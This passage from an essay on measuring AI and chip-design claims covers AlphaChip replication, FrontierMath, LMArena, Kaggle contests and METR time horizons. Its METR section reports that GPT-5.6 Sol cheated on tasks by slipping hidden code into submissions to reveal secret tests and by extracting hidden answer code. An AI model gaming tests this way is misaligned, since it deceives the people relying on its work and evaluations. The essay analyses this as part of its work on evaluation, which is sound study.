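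Markov's critique also raised suspicions of fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a court declaration stating that the Google employee who had voiced such a suspicion admitted he had no evidence for it.

### When a failed replication counts

The objections to the 2023 test rest on an argument that would apply to many large computations:

1. A failed replication counts against a claim only if it met the claim's conditions.
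2. Here the conditions include pre-training on suitable blocks, hundreds of collectors and modern chip designs.
3. Until 2024, only Google could meet them all.
4. Therefore no outsider's failure could count against the claim.

If the conclusion is right, readers can learn nothing from the absence of a successful refutation, because no refutation was possible. They would have to rely on evidence from Google.

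Some good evidence for AlphaChip comes from a May 2020 comparison with two commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one program by 13 blocks to 4 with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1 with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first program had been equally good, AlphaChip would have won 13 or more of the 17 untied comparisons only about 2.5% of the time. But Google chose the blocks and ran the comparison, and its software licences prevent it from naming the two programs.

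Goldie and colleagues also report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. A company is unlikely to put poor layouts in chips worth billions of dollars, so the layouts were probably good, but their use does not show that well-tuned annealing would have done worse.

The weak point in the argument is the first premise. A test that misses some of the conditions still provides evidence, though less of it. Suppose AlphaChip beats annealing on 90% of designs with full resources and 50% with reduced resources if the claim is true, but on 20% with either if the claim is false. A loss with full resources is then 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and a loss with reduced resources is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely. One loss with reduced resources should hardly change anyone's mind, but five on unrelated designs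 would together be about ten times as likely if the claim is false.

It is hard to decide how much the missing resources matter. Claimants who wait until a test has failed to say that they matter can always find another difference that might explain the failure. They should publish measurements of how much the resources affect their result before anyone tries to replicate it.

### Making the claim testable

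Reporting results at several compute budgets would help groups with fewer GPUs check a method. If Google published AlphaChip's results on a public design with 2, 4, 8 and 16 GPUs, a university group with four could try to match the four-GPU result. If it did worse, a lack of GPUs could not be the reason. If it succeeded, the results for larger budgets would be more credible, though still unconfirmed. Google's researchers published some results of this kind in 2022. The best layouts appeared only with eight GPUs, the largest number they tried, so these results don't show what the outsiders lost by having eight instead of 16.

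Releasing trained weights and test cases removes more obstacles to replication. Google's weights let outsiders test a model pre-trained on 20 secret blocks without access to the blocks. These tests are the strongest evidence against AlphaChip's superiority because they used the inventors' own trained program. Google could still argue that weights trained on TPU blocks suit other chips less well, and it has not released the TPU test blocks needed to settle this. Developers who release weights also need to list the training designs so that outsiders can rule out leakage between training and test designs.

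The critics were slow to share files too. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the 45 nm netlists (lists of components and connections) behind the 2023 results and never got them. Cheng and colleagues say all code and data for the updated test are now public. Withholding files prolonged this dispute, as it did with the Berkeley group's water code.

The most convincing test would be for the claimant to run its own method on designs that outsiders choose, as in CASP. Google came close to this when its engineers ran their code on the San Diego group's 45 nm version of Ariane and got similar results. But they did so without pre-training, and Goldie and colleagues say the engineers had objected to other parts of the study.

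For a full test, an organiser could send ten unpublished designs to Google, Cadence and the San Diego group with a common deadline and compute budget. The organiser would finish all the layouts with the same software, and engineers would rank them without knowing who made them, as in Google's 2020 study. Entrants would have to keep logs so that nobody could secretly improve a layout by hand. The main obstacle is finding modern designs, which companies guard closely. Ricursive's founders are already promoting a new approach that lays out a whole chip at once, so even a decisive test of AlphaChip would be weak evidence about their current product.

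### Tuning the baseline with equal care

A fair comparison also requires a strong baseline. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that their method beat simulated annealing. Cheng and colleagues gave annealing extra kinds of moves and later added a 1994 technique for concentrating parallel runs on the most promising layouts. These changes make annealing a better test of AlphaChip, but improving only one of the methods can also bias the comparison.

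Equal tuning is easier when all the methods are public and need little enough computing to run many times. Wen and colleagues took advantage of this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a study of optimisers, the rules that adjust a language model's internal numbers during training. Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, but inventors of alternatives had claimed theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

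Each optimiser has its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. Suppose a team tunes its new optimiser carefully and trains a model in 60 hours. Training the same model with AdamW, using settings copied from an older paper, takes 100 hours, so the team reports a speed-up of 1.67. If AdamW would take only 66 hours with equally careful tuning, the real speed-up is 1.1.

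Wen and colleagues tuned ten optimisers on models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the standard recommendation for a model's size. The best optimisers trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but the largest only about 1.1 times as fast.

Two of their other findings support Google's side of the chip dispute. The best settings for one optimiser can be poor for another, just as proxy-cost weights chosen for one manufacturing process may not suit another. The ranking of two optimisers can also reverse late in training, so stopping a comparison early may give the wrong result.

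Even this study cannot rule out an advantage that appears only at larger scale. The largest commercial language models have far more than 1.2 billion parameters, and an inventor could claim that a new optimiser does better on models of that size. The shrinking speed-ups make such an advantage unlikely, but only a group able to train such a model several times could check.

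## AI benchmarks with hidden questions and unequal access

In the chip dispute, outsiders could run Google's program but could not get most of its test cases. With the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, outsiders usually write the test questions but the companies keep the models, so a tester has to send the questions to a company's servers.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Leaked questions can inflate a company's score, and so can testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. CASP guards against both by hiding the structures and scoring all entrants in the same season. Two influential AI benchmarks, FrontierMath and LMArena, offer only part of this protection.

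### Who can see FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, so a computer can do the marking. The problems were unpublished, so they should not have been in any model's training data. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of them.

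OpenAI paid for the work, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this without permission, which Epoch obtained shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was involved. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems, and the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

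OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material, according to The Decoder. Outsiders cannot check whether it has kept this promise, which may not cover every use of the problems. If OpenAI released whichever of several candidate models did best on FrontierMath, it would not have trained on the problems, but the score would still be too high, for the same reason as the chemist's when she chose among twenty versions of her program. OpenAI's rivals could not do this, because they do not have the problems.

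The 50 held-out problems are the main safeguard, but Epoch was still finishing them when it published these terms, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. The set is also small, so comparing scores would reveal a model that had memorised the solutions but could miss a modest advantage. If a model solved 60% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 50% of the 50 others, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

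Testing also exposes the questions to other companies. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Many companies let customers choose not to have their questions stored, but the tester has to trust them to comply. By this rule, FrontierMath stops being blind for a company the first time Epoch tests one of that company's models, although the company still doesn't have the solutions.

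### Why o3 had two scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. On 18 April 2025, after the model's release, Epoch published its own result of about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. The two tests differed in the version of the model, the set of problems and the amount of computing power used.

OpenAI had changed o3 before releasing it. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, called the public o3 "a different model" and said it was smaller than the one it had tested before the release. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had optimised the released version for cost and usefulness.

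The problems had also changed. OpenAI probably used a set of 180, and Epoch used 290 from a later release. A score of a quarter on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set had contained all 45, the December version of o3 would have scored at least 16% (45/290), even if it failed every new problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had made ten problems public and left them out of the private set. If o3 had solved all ten, its minimum score would fall to 12% (35/290). So the new problems could explain most of the drop only if o3 had failed almost all of them.

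The amount of computing power probably mattered most. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The lower one matched what Epoch found months later. OpenAI published both scores before it changed the model for release, so much of the gap between them must come from how it ran the model. Epoch also measured a lower score than OpenAI had reported for the smaller o3-mini, 11% compared with 32%, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

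Glazer did not know how OpenAI had produced the higher scores. He suggested that it might have used extreme amounts of computing, extra tools, a better harness or a majority vote over many attempts. A vote can help a great deal. If a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the most common answer from 100 attempts will almost always be right.

Glazer had also read o3-mini's working from its high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors. This suggests that o3-mini was solving the problems rather than recalling answers, but it is evidence about that model only. Glazer was also fairly sure that the public could not get such results from the released models. The 25% score may well have been genuine, but the 10% score was more useful to a customer deciding whether to pay for o3.

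Epoch AI now gives every model the same harness. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and read and write at most a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. If it reaches 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer. These limits prevent a company from running one entry a hundred times as long as another, but they do not give all models equal computing, since larger models need more processor time per token.

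### Faulty answer keys

When Epoch launched FrontierMath, it had a second group of reviewers check a random sample of problems. About 1 in 20 had errors, Epoch AI reported, which it compared to the rate in other major benchmarks. In June 2026 it released a corrected version of the whole benchmark:

| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
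| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share is about eight times the first estimate. Either the sample was very small, or the second reviewers missed most of the errors, or Epoch later corrected smaller errors that it had not counted at first. The problems are so hard that few people can check them, and keeping them secret excludes most of those who could. If the test had been public, thousands of readers might have found the errors within weeks.

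Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of 100 problems, and a model that solves one of these gets no credit. A model that can solve 10% of the problems loses about one point, a small part of its 91 apparent failures. A model that can solve 95% loses 9.5 points and scores 85.5. About two thirds of its apparent failures are correct answers, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a perfect model.

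SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, had the same problem. It consists of 500 real faults in public software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. In 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark and SWE-bench Pro, a harder one of the same kind. The audit of SWE-bench Verified, described in The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, covered the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs.

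That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but faulty tests are probably much rarer among those, since models usually passed them. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Tests that reject correct repairs lower a model's score, while memorizing the original repair can raise it by letting the model pass even unfair tests. A rise from 80% to 85% might therefore come from better programming or more memorization.

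OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it had an interest in how people read the scores. But anyone can repeat its audit, because the tasks and tests are public. Outsiders would need permission to audit FrontierMath in the same way.

### The hardest tier and the unsolved problems

When Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 remaining problems private, so this score corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

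Astra could hardly have scored so well if many answers in the key were still wrong. But OpenAI made the model, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Similar scores from companies without that access would be good evidence that Astra could have scored as well without it.

Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no known solution to leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have seriously tried to solve. Epoch includes a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, so nobody has to read a long machine-written proof for every attempt. A faulty verification program could still accept a wrong answer, and someone may already have solved an "open" problem in an obscure paper.

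Another test uses 68 of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved 2 of them within a fixed budget and 5 across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. Its score is therefore 3% or 7%, depending on how much the tester spends. These scores were reported with a budget, unlike OpenAI's first figures for o3.

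### LMArena: votes instead of an answer key

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Anyone can type a question on its website, compare answers from two models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site hides the models' names, so voters, like CASP's assessors, do not know whose model they are judging. Users supply new questions every day.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model i has a strength π_i, and the chance that it beats model j is

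P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so two models' scores can be compared even if voters never judged them against each other. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from Chatbot Arena. They found that companies could test many variants of an unreleased model under false names, see the scores and publish only one. Meta had 27 such variants on the site before its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories.

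Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which makes competing models. The study began after they noticed that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. Their motives don't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of many scores, though they are a reason to look closely at the rest of the paper.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant will look about 20 points better than it is.

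The standard error depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its votes, n votes give a standard error of roughly

(400 / ln 10) × 2/√n = 347/√n points

if one ignores ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores. The table uses this formula to give the average overstatement, in points.

| Equal variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 12,000 votes each |
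|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 | 23 | 14 | 7 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of variants, so a company that tests only ten can get most of it. Twenty points is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

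Arena replied that these scores did not differ significantly, since each had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores with such margins will choose the higher one, and luck alone will raise its ranking.

Arena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's simulation gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the 14 in the table and so plausible for identical variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena, argues that the paper's simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

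The objection is fair, but most companies would gain from both real quality and luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the measurement errors. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14 points, and the highest will on average be 28 points above the mean. Half of that lead is real and half is luck, so the released model's score should fall by about 14 points when new users vote on it, provided that Arena discards the earlier votes.

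Even a real gain can mislead, since a variant may be better only at pleasing voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customised a Llama 4 entry "to optimize for human preference" and had not made this clear enough. Arena said it would add the version that the public could download. The published score, like OpenAI's first score for o3, belonged to a different model from the one that most people would use.

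In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison was disappointed that the response did not address the problem of selection. If a company can quietly drop its lower-scoring variants, readers also lose useful information about how reliably it builds good models.

### Unequal shares of the votes

Companies can also learn from the questions, because a company that runs its model on its own servers sees everything users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

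Arena objected that the paper had left out most open models, and said their true share was 40.9%. But the paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the total. The imbalance between individual companies is clearer. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of votes, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large companies have more of those models.

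This data is useful because some questions recur. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To estimate the value of the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested the copies against a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model as judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On a general knowledge test, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

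Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the live site's, but that correlation comes from models without this kind of training. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model with Arena's questions, but not how many points a company would gain with real voters.

The charge about removing models is weaker. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88–89% of the open models and 80% of the closed ones, which is a small difference. Failing to list the other models as retired did make the leaderboard harder to check.

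### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Arena had done neither by October 2026. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. But once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or hide the score.

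Arena has adopted other protections. If it tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models. A company that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if that turns out to be false.

The preliminary label guards against a lucky early score only if readers notice it and the old votes lose their influence. If Arena kept 1,000 votes from before the release and added 2,000 new ones, an initial overstatement of 20 points would shrink to about 7. Using only the new votes would remove it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that excluding old votes is practical, since in July 2026 Arena recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast after a given date.

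The changelog also records faults that Arena itself found. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from a new kind of comparison, made in the middle of an existing conversation. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula. Outsiders can inspect the code but get only some of the votes, so they can check the method more easily than the published ranking.

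### Contests that run the entrants' code

Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google's data-science site Kaggle, argue that contests offer better protection. Kaggle's code contests are a form of model-to-data testing, so the hidden questions stay with the organiser. Kaggle runs the teams' programs on its own machines without a network connection, so the programs can't use outside services. All teams have the same deadline and the same limits on hardware and running time.

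This kind of contest solves several of the problems with FrontierMath and Arena. A team cannot see the questions in advance, spend a hundred times as much on computing as its rivals or substitute a special version of its model for the test. Because all the teams answer the questions in the same contest, it does not matter if the questions leak afterwards.

An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, at the level of national competitions, because the entrants' models had probably seen the old ones on the internet. The Konwinski Prize organisers froze the submitted programs for three months and then tested them on software faults that people had reported in the meantime. Nobody could have leaked these questions before the deadline, because they did not exist yet.

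Contests can still leak information about the test data in less obvious ways. In one Kaggle contest, teams had to find artificial alien signals in data from radio telescopes. The organisers had stored the artificial signals at a slightly lower numerical precision than the real data, which was enough to identify them. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, some teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of competing teams find such faults quickly, and that the organisers can then correct them for everyone.

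Repeated submissions seem to distort rankings less than one might expect. Sculley and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle contests by Rebecca Roelofs and others, in which teams could see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest. The ranking from those scores was a good guide to the final ranking on hidden data, even with thousands of teams. Kaggle also publishes the final ranking, whereas a company on Arena can withhold a disappointing result.

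The main objection is that the most capable models cannot take part. To enter GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to hand a copy to Kaggle, which belongs to one of its main competitors. The hardware limit would probably exclude such a model anyway. A contest can therefore show which team made the best use of downloadable models within a fixed budget, but not how good the leading commercial models are, which is what most users of FrontierMath and Arena want to know.

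For companies that offer their models only over a network, Sculley and colleagues propose a common standard under which the companies would avoid collecting or training on test data, but this again depends on trust. An organiser could reduce the need for trust by scheduling the test like a contest. Each company would name one version of its model before mathematicians wrote new problems. The organiser would then send the problems to all the companies on the same day and publish every score.

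Such a test would need new questions every time. A set as hard as FrontierMath takes many experts to write and, judging by the 2026 corrections, many more to check. The organiser would also have to trust that no company secretly changed its model or had people help with the answers. The companies would still control how much computing went into each answer, so the organiser would need to publish the computing cost beside the score.

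## How measurement choices change an AI score

Even with secret questions and a correct answer key, testers have to choose how to run a model and how to turn its successes and failures into a score. These choices can change the result severalfold. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks that take people 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on the same puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

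### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

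Professionals with about five years' experience did most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks nobody had a usable time, so the researchers estimated one. They then ran each model about eight times on each task, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

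p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the time horizon, and β is the slope, or how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon, t, must satisfy 0.6 × log₂(10/t) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Then log₂(10/t) is about 2.31, and t is about 2 hours. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons.

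The name "time horizon" also misleads people. The hours are hours of human labour, and the model may need far more or less time. In January, one of the measure's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than any one model's horizon. If the eight-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the models' measured horizons will be too long, but the rate of growth will change much less.

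METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but the best models soon solved some of the hardest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so METR had few failures to use in estimating an upper limit.

### METR tests its own assumptions

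In March, METR (2026) published a study of how much its results depended on the analysis. At the start of that month, it had removed a penalty on steep slopes (a form of regularisation) from its program because the penalty made every fitted curve too shallow. This correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The table gives the effect of this correction and of the other choices on recent models.

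| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the set contains | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Using another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Using only the private tasks | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Mostly down |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% (0–60%) | Up by perhaps 20% (0–50%) |
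| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% | Little change |
| Dropping the shortest tasks, or weighting all tasks equally | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance.

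About 15% of the tasks are public, and a model might have seen them in training. Without them, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, with the success rate on one rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of this type, so leakage is probably not the explanation, but a few tasks still added nearly five hours to its time horizon.

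The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of professionals' completion times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest tasks in the set are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, METR added more error to the lengths, measured the effect, and extrapolated back to zero error. The extrapolation is rough, and METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

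METR also tried some of these choices together on Opus 4.6. It used four of its curves and two sets of tasks, with and without the correction for task lengths, for a total of 16 combinations. The resulting horizons range from about 5 to 12 hours, and the headline figure is the highest. (METR gives the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, from which one can calculate the rest.)

METR had used essentially the same method since 2025, so it did not pick the method to favor this model. All 16 values lie within METR's published interval. The highest is a little more than twice the lowest, a small difference compared with the growth from seconds to hours since 2019. But it is large enough to create or remove an apparent acceleration that is based on one or two recent models.

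### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness (the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory).

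| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, solves it honestly four times, cheats three times and fails once. Its success rate is 4/8 (50%) if cheating counts as failure, 4/5 (80%) if those runs are excluded and 7/8 (88%) if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all eight runs, the three rates are 0%, undefined and 100%.

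The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits a customer who wants the work done properly. It may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes measures how well the model can get a passing mark, which is different from how well it can do the task. Discarding cheats can remove whole tasks from the results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on several informative long tasks that no data remained for them.

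METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be a better way to narrow the range. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a tester would have to report these too. No scoring rule can deal with undetected cheating, since the program marks it as success.

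### Outsiders reanalyse the data

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, could test the method without paying for model runs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they first reproduced METR's chart using a version of the logistic curve in which all models have the same slope. METR's own study had found that this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beat the usual version on 11 of 12 measures.

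They then dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Their more flexible curve predicted the held-out results even better. On that curve, difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, crossing most of the flat stretch. Some of the growth in those years may therefore reflect the tasks that METR happened to choose. That explanation does not apply to later growth, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

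*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models the same data as exponential decay. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of success is 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, compared with 2 hours in the logistic example. A user who needs reliable work would therefore get different estimates of how long a task the model can handle, even though the 50% horizon is the same.

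Another critic objected to how few tasks determine the score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's score by training on them, even by accident. The post also criticises the fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noting that the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but that failing every task of two to four hours lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. METR's wide intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for training on the topics.

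All these analyses use METR's tasks and human times, so they cannot test whether either is suitable. Researchers have found that the method works on other tasks, but that the numbers depend on the setting. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to mathematical programming puzzles and describes the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the human baseline and the type of task. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Keeping only the questions with measured human times made most horizons slightly shorter and the doubling time longer, but the smaller data set made both results very uncertain.

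### Whose hours, and which tasks?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He calls the tasks contrived and the human testers a very small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged that their tasks were unusually tidy. A program can score all of them, and none involves working with other people or agents. To see whether this distorts the trend, they rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is a fair answer to doubts about the trend, but the horizon remains a poor estimate of the office work a model can do.

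The choice of human testers can matter even more than Witkin suggests. Kwa and colleagues tested models on repairs to METR's software and found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. At these ratios, a maintainer would need between 33 minutes and 2 hours to do 10 hours of a contractor's work, so a manager who reads "10 hours" as an experienced colleague's time would expect far too much of the model.

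The measured times also exclude failed attempts. On the tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If slower workers were more likely to give up, the recorded times are too short, and so are the horizons. METR lists this in its March study among the problems it has not yet modelled.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

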